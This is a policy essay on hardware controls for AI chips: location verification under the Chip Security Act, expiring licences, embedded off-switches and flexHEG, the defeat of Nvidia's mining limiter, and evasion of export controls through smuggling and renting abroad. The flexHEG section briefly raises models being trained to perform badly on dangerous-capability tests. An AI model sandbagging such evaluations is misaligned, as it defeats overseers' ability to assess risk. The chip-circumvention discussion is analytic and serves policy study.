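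The text also lists things it does not direct the department to do. One is to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's working, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", which would stop a chip remotely or outside a permitted area. Another is to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the measure by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, describes it as explicitly forbidding kill switches, but the wording only limits what the measure orders the department to do. It doesn't ban anyone from building a kill switch.

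Within two years of enactment, and then every year for three years, the department would have to consider whether to strengthen the mechanisms. Each review would include an estimate of the cost of defeating them "at-scale". That is the right thing to measure, because a location check that costs $10 million to break the first time is still weak if smugglers can then break it for $50 a chip.

### Can chipmakers do it?

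The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. He summed up their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Newsroom America's report on his interview with *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

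Foster supports the bill and his account is second-hand, but it fits the other evidence. IAPS thought that software on existing chips would probably be enough, and Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, writes that developers have demonstrated timing checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. Calling the basic method "infeasible" therefore looks wrong. "Untested" is fairer, because a demonstration with a willing owner does not show how the system would perform across many thousands of chips against smugglers trying to beat it.

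### Is location worth knowing?

Supporters argue that location checks would let US regulators approve more chip sales with less risk. CAIS Action Fund says the present choice is between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and looser ones, which let smugglers divert American chips. Under Huizenga's text, the department would consider whether it could relax export controls for chips with security mechanisms, but it would not be committed to doing so. In an interview for Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025), John Villasenor, who teaches engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned that compulsory tracking could undermine the aim of keeping America ahead in AI. The outcome depends largely on how foreign buyers react to chips that report to American servers.

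Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* objects that location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company, or it might be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would give the same result in both cases. The article also argues that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale, but that objection is weaker against this bill, which requires neither constant tracking nor a precise position.

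The objection about context is correct, but how much it matters depends on the rule the government is enforcing. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, user and use as separate things to verify. An inspector enforcing a ban on sending chips to China needs to know their location. But if the rule is that a Chinese military laboratory must not use the chip, even over the internet, a perfect location check could still miss every violation.

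Some critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that it calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. A site owner who knows the date can hide incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive, and Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors use surprise for this reason. An owner whose chips are missing would have to bring in substitutes rather than hide equipment, but advance warning helps with that too. The Commerce Department could solve the problem by requiring surprise visits in its rules, because "periodic" audits can be unannounced.

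Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long and suspects that industry pressure lengthened them. The deadlines are maximums, so the department could act sooner. A six-month delay matters more for chips than it might for other goods, because the June text covers chips when somebody exports or transfers them, and does not clearly cover chips that are already abroad and stay where they are.

### When a chip stops answering

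A smuggler can evade a location check by disconnecting the chip from the landmark servers, which is easier than faking a fast answer. IAPS compares location checks to the registers that mobile networks use to refuse stolen phones. But a phone is of little use without a network, while a chip can train a model inside a private data centre without contacting an outside server. Location checks will catch only careless smugglers unless something is done about chips that stop responding.

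Silence often has an innocent cause. A chip may be broken, in storage, switched off or behind a badly configured firewall. Suppose that companies have exported a million chips, that smugglers have taken 10,000 of them, and that all of those are silent. If 3 per cent of the other 990,000 are also silent in a given month, that adds 29,700 chips, and only about one silent chip in four is in a smuggler's hands. Now suppose that regulators ask the owners for an explanation and nine in ten of the innocent cases are cleared up. About three in four of the remaining silent chips would then be smuggled ones. (All these figures are invented, but any rare offence poses the same problem.)

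IAPS expects regulators to watch groups of chips that share a buyer or a shipping company instead of following each chip separately. If 2,000 chips from one order stop responding in the same week, random hardware faults are an unlikely explanation.

A chip could be restricted automatically if nobody can verify its location. IAPS mentions "region locking", in which the chip stops working, much as some printers reject cartridges from another part of the world. A milder version would only slow the chip's connections to other chips until the owner explained why its location could not be verified. Either would remove the benefit of disconnecting a chip. But in the example above, an automatic lock would also shut down 29,700 honestly owned chips in a month, some of them perhaps in hospitals or banks. Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require any such automatic response, which seems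 sensible given error rates like these.

The alternative is to have people handle the response. Regulators could give the buyer a few weeks to repair the connection or account for the chips, then send an inspector, and stop approving sales to a buyer who refused the visit. Losing access to the next generation of chips would be a serious penalty for a real cloud company, but it would matter little to a shell company that a smuggler had set up to make one purchase. For new or little-known buyers, regulators could instead approve large orders in instalments, and release each one only after the chips in the previous one had responded from the right place.

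In the chain of detection, identification and judgment, pings raise the chance of detection, and a record of who bought each chip raises the chance of identifying a suspect. The June text would let the department keep such a record, but it is weaker on reporting. Cotton's original bill required licence holders to report diversion and tampering, whereas the June text only lets the department require a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is not in a forbidden place. If the final rules left that requirement out and companies ran the servers themselves, a thousand chips could stop responding to pings without anyone telling the government.

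## Can a chip be made to refuse to run without permission?

Regulators lose track of a chip's location as soon as somebody disconnects it, but the chip keeps working. Offline licensing would discourage disconnection by letting a chip run only while it holds a valid signed permit, or licence. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down. The chip doesn't need a constant network connection, because its owner can collect new licences by email and load them by hand.

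Two later designs go further. Embedded off-switches would spread thousands of separate licence checks across a chip. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would add a second processor to check what the chip is computing. All of these designs are still mainly proposals. The closest product sold so far is a limiter that Nvidia put on gaming cards in 2021 to discourage cryptocurrency mining, and somebody defeated it completely after about 15 months.

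### Licences that run out

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a deliberately simple form of offline licensing. A licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs the file with a private key. Each chip stores the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. The chip then works as follows:

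1. When it starts up, it searches its memory for a licence that names it, has a valid signature and has a higher serial number than any licence it has used before.
2. If it finds none, it reports this and does no calculations.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and returns to step 1.

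Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an AI chip, the licence would last a little under seven days.

The key that signs licences is never in the chip, unlike the key used in location checks. An owner who takes the chip apart will not find the signing key and has to disable the licence check instead.

A licence controls whether a chip may run, but not where it runs or what it computes. A front company in Singapore could apply for licences and forward them to chips in China. The regulator would have to detect this some other way, for instance by sending an inspector and then refusing licences for any missing chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes combining licensing with location checks, so that new chips would have to prove their location to work.

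Regulators could also stop issuing licences altogether, for example if somebody discovered a dangerous new AI capability. Chip owners might hoard licences in case this happened. To prevent that, Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

A chip need not stop completely when its licence expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, describes a form of licensing that lets the chip keep running at reduced capacity. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for slowing chips down because not every threat calls for a complete halt and a shutdown would disrupt other work on the same system. Slowing seems the better default for missed paperwork, since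 a hospital that renewed late could keep using its chips, though at a lower speed.

The main advantage of Petrie's simple version is that it could be ready quickly. It needs only a change to the firmware, the built-in code that starts and runs a device, so chipmakers might be able to add it to chips they have already sold. The chip must be able to reject altered or outdated firmware, and it needs some memory that its owner can't rewrite. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has all these features. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a more robust version six months, and a hardware version in new chips two to four years. The firmware version would still be vulnerable to physical attacks, although Petrie thought these might be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

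### Thousands of locks on one chip

With a firmware lock, an owner who defeats one check can use the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of "security blocks" into each chip. Each block is a small circuit that controls an essential function nearby, such as adding numbers or routing data. If a block stops working, the calculations that pass through it go wrong.

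Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers up. To get more, the block generates a new random number, which the owner sends to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser returns a signed licence for that number. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, which then falls by one with every operation. An old licence won't work because it doesn't match the new number.

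Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, after the handles that stop a train when the driver lets go. The alternative is a remote off switch, but its signal may never reach a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place.

The blocks would take up little room. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, the microscopic switches that make up a chip, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

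People who defend computers often say they must win every time, while an attacker must win only once. Petrie argues that embedded blocks reverse this. Suppose an attacker has to disable every block, and can disable any one of them without damaging the chip 99.9 per cent of the time (an invented figure). With 1,000 blocks, the chance of success is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent, and with 10,000 it is about 1 in 22,000.

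These figures slightly overstate the design's security, because Petrie thinks an attacker might only have to disable most of the blocks rather than all of them. They also hold only if each block fails independently. Ten thousand copies of one circuit share any mistake in its design, so an attack that exploits the mistake could work on all of them. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs on each chip, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none.

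Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, doubts in the survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that 40,000 transistors are enough. Makers of payment cards have found that protecting a small circuit from physical attack takes extra space, power and design work, and Ansari thinks Petrie's figure leaves little room for this. But even blocks five times as large would fill only 2.5 per cent of an H100, so the problem looks solvable with more money and effort.

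The keys that sign licences are a more serious weakness, because redundancy on the chip doesn't protect them. Anyone who stole them could license any number of chips without tampering with the hardware. If somebody destroyed every copy, even legitimately owned chips would stop working permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie's precautions include backups in several countries, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several parties must cooperate to sign a licence, though choosing those parties is both a political and a technical problem.

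### A processor that checks the rules

FlexHEG is the most ambitious of the designs because it would enforce rules about what a chip does. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, written for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. Each AI chip and its memory would sit in a sealed, tamper-proof enclosure. A second processor in the enclosure, the guarantee processor, would sit between the chip and the outside world and could read everything that went in or out.

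The guarantee processor could just report how chips are used. Suppose two rival states agree to limit the computation used to train any model, but neither wants the other's inspectors to see its models. The guarantee processors in a data centre could count the operations on every chip, combine the totals and sign a statement that the training run stayed under the limit, without revealing the exact total, the training data or the model.

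It could also enforce rules. According to Petrie and colleagues, it could:

- demand a licence only for computations above a certain size
- stop a training run if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous capabilities
- encrypt a finished model so that it would run only on approved devices with its safeguards in place.

Rules based on a count of operations are easier to enforce than rules based on a test of capabilities. The count is fairly objective, but the test is less reliable because a developer might train a model to do badly on it. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. A tamper-proof processor can guarantee that a test took place, but not that the test was a good one.

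The rules could be written by the chip's owner, or by a group of states that would have to agree on any change. To keep the rules current, the guarantee processor could block the chip unless the owner installed an update about every three months. The whole design would be open for anyone to inspect, because no state would trust secret code from a rival.

If anyone interfered with the enclosure, it would erase the secrets inside, including the key that signs statements. It could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains when each response is needed. For claims about the past, the enclosure only needs to be tamper-evident, which means certain to show that somebody has altered it. For promises about the future, breaking the seals must also ruin the chips. Otherwise, a state that had promised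 not to train a large model could break the seals openly, accept the blame and train the model anyway.

Self-destruction is expensive if the alarm is false. If, hypothetically, one chip in a thousand had a false alarm each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips at $30,000 each would lose $3 million of equipment a year. Petrie and Aarne therefore list keeping false alarms rare among their design goals.

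The designers have become a little less ambitious. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) called it essential that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without ruining the device. In their 2025 report, Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they concede that early ones may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

### How far has anyone built them?

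Ansari rates 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware, on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ratings for the measures closest to those described here are as follows.

| Measure | Ansari's rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections, export controls | Currently deployable | Working systems exist |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research |
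| Remote permits that build on existing commercial chip security | Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Hardware licences, off-switches, flexHEG | Requires R&D | Plausible, but without working prototypes |
| Training runs that several parties must jointly approve | Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it |

The ratings come from published literature rather than tests, and where sources disagreed Ansari chose the more cautious view. They are still useful because they separate the machinery for a licence check, much of which already exists, from a lock that can withstand a determined owner, which nobody has yet shown. On the existing machinery, Ansari cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which compares offline licensing with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that keeps some processor features locked until a customer has the right to use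 them.

Petrie's estimate of six months doesn't contradict Ansari's rating of "requires R&D", because Petrie was estimating the time to write firmware, while Ansari was rating hardware meant to withstand much stronger attackers.

New chips also have to replace old ones, which adds to the delay. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the previous generation would remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start. They wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for a wave of data-centre construction, but even if manufacturers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, the changeover would have taken until between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

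Petrie and Aarne therefore also considered quicker routes. A company other than the chipmaker could replace a part that plugs into existing machines, such as the network card, with one that contains a guarantee processor. An owner could separate such a part from the chip more easily, so it would need its own enclosure.

### Nvidia's limiter on mining

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for video games. The cards were good at the repetitive calculations needed to mine Ethereum's currency, ether. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that software for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and slow it by about half. Miners could instead buy a separate line of cards that had no display outputs and were useless for games.

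TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes an Nvidia spokesman as saying that a "secure handshake" between the card's driver (the software a computer uses to control the card), its chip and its firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

Nvidia then lifted the limit itself, by accident. Less than three weeks after the card went on sale on 25 February, Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reported that the company had released a test driver that lacked part of the limiting code. The card accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature, which shows who released a piece of software but not whether they meant to. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and it had no expiry date. The damage was partial because the driver was for Windows,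 while most industrial miners used Linux, and because some other checks still worked.

In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to three more models, but only to newly made cards, according to its *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Miners gradually found ways around it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* describes one program that recovered up to 70 per cent of a card's full mining speed. Another used the idle 30 per cent to mine a second currency at the same time. This was avoision, because it left the limit on Ethereum mining in place but defeated its purpose. One supposed "unlocker" turned out to be malware.

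In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that removed the limit entirely on almost every model. Tom's Hardware tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti, and the card's mining speed rose from 77 million calculations a second to almost 110 million. The software did not unlock two recent models with a newer version of the limiter, but Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported that within weeks NiceHash had recovered 90 per cent of their speed. Nvidia restored the limiter in a new driver, but Guru3D's *NVIDIA Re-Enables LHR On Its Graphics Cards With New Driver* pointed out that miners could keep the old one.

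By then the limiter hardly mattered, because card prices were falling and in September 2022 Ethereum changed its design and stopped needing miners. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reports that Nvidia dropped the limiter the next month. The limiter remained partly effective through most of the shortage it was meant to ease. Whether it got many more cards to gamers is much less clear, because a card that mines at 70 per cent of full speed can still be worth buying for mining.

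### What carries over to AI chips

The accidental driver is the most worrying precedent because any lock that relies on the manufacturer's signature can fail through one mistake at the manufacturer or one bribed employee. AI chips have rollback protection, which is a partial remedy. The chip stores a version number that can only increase, and it rejects any firmware older than that number. If the gaming cards had worked this way, Nvidia could have made updated cards reject the faulty driver. But the number increases only when someone installs newer firmware, so an owner who found a flaw could keep it by not updating. A regulator might close this gap by refusing to renew the chip's licence until the owner had updated.

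The limiter also had a harder task than a licence check. It had to pick out one kind of calculation from everything else a card might be doing, and miners could change their software until the limiter no longer recognised it. Petrie thinks offline licensing would probably be simpler to build, because a chip only has to count clock cycles, whatever it is computing. FlexHEG rules about particular kinds of training would have the same problem as the limiter. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work.

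The attackers would differ too. By Smith's estimate, an unlocked RTX 3060 earned its owner about $5 a day, and anyone could break the lock for almost nothing by downloading NiceHash's program. Far fewer people own large numbers of AI chips, and many of the owners are cloud companies that need Nvidia's repairs, warranties and future products. Petrie suggests making these conditional on installing the licensing firmware. Smugglers have no warranty to lose, though, and breaking the lock may earn them much more than $5 a day.

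### The owner has the chip

A website's operator can watch attacks as they happen, block the attacker and repair the flaw overnight. The designers of a chip lose these advantages when they sell it. The owner can attack it in private for months without anyone noticing the failed attempts. An owner with 10,000 chips could ruin 100 of them in experiments and lose only 1 per cent of the stock, or about $3 million.

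Existing chip security assumes an owner with less reason to attack the chip. In cloud data centres, it mostly protects each customer's data from other customers and from the software that runs the machines. The RAND report that Ansari cites found that the security features on chips such as the H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". In 2025, researchers used cheap equipment to defeat secure-computing hardware that was already in commercial use.

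Ansari argues that it makes little sense to ask whether a chip is tamper-proof without saying who might tamper with it, and distinguishes three tiers of adversary:

- Commercial actors want to avoid fees or reporting duties. They would mostly look for flaws in software, and Ansari thinks that existing techniques can in principle stop them.
- Well-funded groups outside government, working in countries that leave them alone, could attack the hardware physically, but only on selected chips and not on an industrial scale.
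- States have specialised laboratories that could take a chip apart and alter it. Even they would struggle to do this thousands of times, so Ansari worries more that a state might plant a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, which every chip in the production run would then share.

Ansari concludes that protection needs to make circumvention cost more than compliance for companies and private groups, and to leave detectable evidence when a state is responsible. The cost test works for a company that could get a licence but would rather not, but it doesn't suit a buyer who could never get one, because that buyer will compare the cost of an attack with the value of having AI chips at all. The main adversary in Petrie's off-switch paper is such a buyer, a secret project with a budget of $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. It could spend up to $100,000 on each, more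 than three times the price of a $30,000 chip.

### Making each chip a separate problem

The designers can best defend against physical attack by making sure that breaking one chip doesn't help with the next. In the formula K/n + c, this means keeping c high, so that the attacker has to repeat substantial work for every chip. Giving each chip its own secrets helps, as does storing no secrets on it. Embedding thousands of blocks in each chip also multiplies the delicate work needed to break it.

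Suppose that unlocking a chip takes a technician two days and ruins one chip in five (both figures are invented). To get 10,000 working chips, a smuggler would have to buy 12,500 and pay for 25,000 days of skilled work. That would take a hundred technicians about a year of working days, and the 2,500 ruined chips alone would cost $75 million. A billion-dollar project could afford this, but it would have trouble hiding a hundred specialists. A state could pay for the work and keep it secret, so the main effect on a state would be delay.

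This all assumes that the attack has to be physical. If an attacker found a firmware flaw by working on one chip, they could write a program to exploit it on all the others, and c would drop to almost nothing, as it did for miners. Redundant blocks help against this only if their designs really differ, and they don't help against a stolen signing key.

A skilled owner can break into a chip, so another approach is to make sure that tampering leaves evidence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends tamper-evident chips as a relatively feasible next step and thinks they may be secure enough wherever inspectors can occasionally visit (CNAS, 2024). This suits cloud companies in friendly countries, which have a lot to lose if an inspector finds a broken seal. It could also suit states that have signed a treaty and agreed to inspections. Ansari compares this approach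 to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect cheating with nuclear material but have no power to switch off a reactor.

But a broken seal does not deter a government that can keep inspectors out. Stopping such a government requires a lock it cannot break or an enclosure that destroys the chip, and these are the hardest parts to build. O'Gara and colleagues also conclude that robust protection may have to withstand state-level attackers and needs more research.

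Finding a weakness planted during manufacture requires a different kind of inspection. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with the approved design. If the weakness is in every chip, even a small sample will contain it, but the auditors still have to recognise it among billions of transistors.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents firmware locks as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, not as a replacement for export controls. That lower standard seems right for the next few years. A firmware licence would probably stop thieves, careless resellers and companies with a reputation to protect, and it would force better-funded smugglers to find a flaw or set up a laboratory.

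A lock on an AI chip also does not have to last forever. If Petrie and Aarne are right that a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced work 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears, a lock that holds for three years would cover much of the period when unlocking the chip would help someone train a leading model. Nvidia's mining limiter lasted about 15 months before it was completely bypassed. Chips too old to train leading models could still run other people's models, so a lock meant to prevent that would have to hold for much longer.

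## What happens when users move to chips or computing the control does not cover?

A buyer who can't unlock a restricted AI chip may be able to get the same computing power some other way. The best-documented examples come from US export controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022. These have not so far required a lock or tracker inside the chip, but like controls built into chips, they rely on the fact that a few companies design nearly all of the most capable ones. Chinese companies have smuggled chips, bought legal ones that Nvidia designed to fall just under the limits, rented restricted ones abroad and turned to Chinese suppliers. Building a control into American chips would make smuggling harder, but it would do much less to prevent the other three.

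### Smuggling

A chip may be resold several times before reaching its final user, so a front company can buy it from a seller who has no contact with Nvidia. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Researchers get a minimum by adding up the chips in the more than ten schemes that American indictments and journalists have exposed. CNAS and the research group Epoch AI have built statistical models to estimate the rest, but the answer depends heavily on how much smuggling stays hidden. Suppose investigators had found 100,000 chips. The total would be 200,000 if half of all smuggling was hidden, and a million if nine-tenths was.

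*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, uses trade statistics to look for AI servers reaching China through other countries. China records where imports were made, while Taiwan records where it sends its exports. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, China records it as coming from Taiwan, but Taiwan records it as an export to Malaysia. China reports receiving 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. Some of that is legal trade in ordinary servers, but shipments linked to Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which suggests they were AI servers.

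Nanos and colleagues conclude that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips. The prices are good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but they don't show how many units contained restricted chips, and the 1.5-gigawatt figure also relies on SemiAnalysis's private data.

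Individual deals are easier to verify. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced some of them for C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit networks. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Kondi also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

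These purchases and shipments total about $15 million. At $30,000 each, 450,000 chips would be worth $13.5 billion, so the deals C4ADS could trace in public records equal about 0.1 per cent of the estimated trade.

Kondi also studied the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers can send them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) cites reports that the department had stalled the listing for months. If those reports are right, the main obstacle in this case was not a lack of information about where the chips were.

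Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled", as Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that no company could stop smuggling alone. He said he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it thought would divert them, and that he had not suspected Megaspeed.

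Location checks are well suited to this problem because investigators would no longer have to wait for a tip. Nvidia already has software that can report which country some of its chips are in, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology. Huang told the senators that the company had deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. Smugglers won't volunteer to run such software, so it will catch few of them unless somebody follows up on the chips that don't report. Licences that expire would work better, since a smuggled chip would eventually stop working unless its new owner could break the lock or get licences through a front company.

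### Chips designed to fit the rules

Nvidia has also sold chips in China that it designed to comply with the controls. The October 2022 rules covered a chip only if it exceeded a limit on calculating speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The company cut the data speed to 400 gigabytes a second, left the calculating speed unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. It did much the same with the faster H100, which became the H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 rivalled leading American models when it came out in December 2024.

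The government redrew the limits after a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect in November 2023. It dropped the test of data speed and relied mainly on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The new rules also limited performance per square millimetre of silicon, to stop companies from getting round the TPP limit by joining many small chips together.

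Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density. The H20 calculated far more slowly than an H100, but it had more memory and could read it faster, which is valuable for running a trained model. Because the rule limited processing performance but not memory, Nvidia could legally sell Chinese customers a very useful chip.

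In April 2025 the US government also blocked the H20, although CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* notes that Nvidia had designed it to comply with export controls. The government relented within months, and in January 2026 it began considering licences for the H200, which Tang and Tran describe as about six times as powerful as the H20. Sales to China may not exceed half of equivalent sales in the United States, and the buyer must disclose who will use the chips remotely. Tang and Tran doubt that officials can verify much of this once the chips are in China.

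A lock inside the chip would not have stopped Nvidia from selling the A800, H800 or H20, because the sales were legal. Export controls apply when somebody ships a chip, so redrawing the limits did not affect the A800s and H800s already in China. If a lock had made those chips depend on licences that expired, the US government could have declined to renew them. But a buyer who foresaw this would have had a good reason to choose a chip that the government couldn't switch off.

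### Renting chips abroad

A company can train a model without owning chips by renting time on them from a cloud provider, sending its code and data over the internet, and downloading the finished model. Huang told the Senate that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them, as Rogelberg reports in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (2026).

China's largest technology companies openly rented computing abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in Southeast Asian data centres. Carnegie considered such rentals legal at the time, but a company headquartered in China needed a licence to obtain the chips themselves anywhere in the world, as Wise explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements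 Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The Commerce Department changed this on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad that supplies "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or several linked ones. About 760 H100s or 330 B200s would reach that limit. Tencent's 15,000 B200s would be about 45 times the limit.

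The requirement applies only if the supplier has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use the chips, so suppliers are expected to investigate who owns their customers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips. Those restrictions matter most to operators that plan to expand. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion, but mostly exempts American-owned companies there.

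The early effects look large. Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, by SemiAnalysis's count (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Nanos and colleagues cite reports that server makers have stopped deliveries to Southeast Asian customers and that banks have put loans on hold. Some of the delayed deals may still go ahead with licences or move to another country. Konstantin Pilz, founder of the research initiative Center for Technology and Statecraft, told Rogelberg that smugglers would probably shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

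The rule does not cover data centres in the United States or commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos people see. Pilz's group estimates that US data centres provide about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips, and attributes most of that share to ByteDance. It expects ByteDance to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from US cloud providers by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

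If the central figures are for the same period, Chinese companies rent the equivalent of at least 460,000 such chips worldwide. Renting would be comparable in scale to smuggling, and probably more important, since many of the smuggled chips were older and slower. But some of the American rentals may not be for Chinese AI development. ByteDance still owns 19.9 per cent of TikTok's US business, which needs its own computing. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would make clear that export controls can extend to cloud services.

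Any threshold also gives customers a reason to divide their work. Tang and Tran reported in February that experts had discussed a job split among ten clusters of chips, each below the limit, and concluded that regulators might have to set the limit ten times lower to catch it. That would bring many harmless customers under closer monitoring. The November rule partly addresses splitting by counting linked data centres together. Training across separate sites is also harder, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

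A location check would not prevent renting, because rented chips stay where their owner said they would be. An expiring licence could let regulators punish a data centre that broke the rule, even if it needed no new chips. But someone would still have to find out who the customers were, and the cloud provider could do that much more easily than a control on the chip could.

Washington can control rented computing more easily than smuggled chips. Cloud providers already measure each customer's computing use and can cut a customer off immediately, whereas nobody can recall a chip from a private data centre in China. Tang and Tran warn that tighter rules on renting could push some companies back towards smuggled hardware. The new rule will work much better if enforcement against smuggling also improves.

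### Huawei's chips

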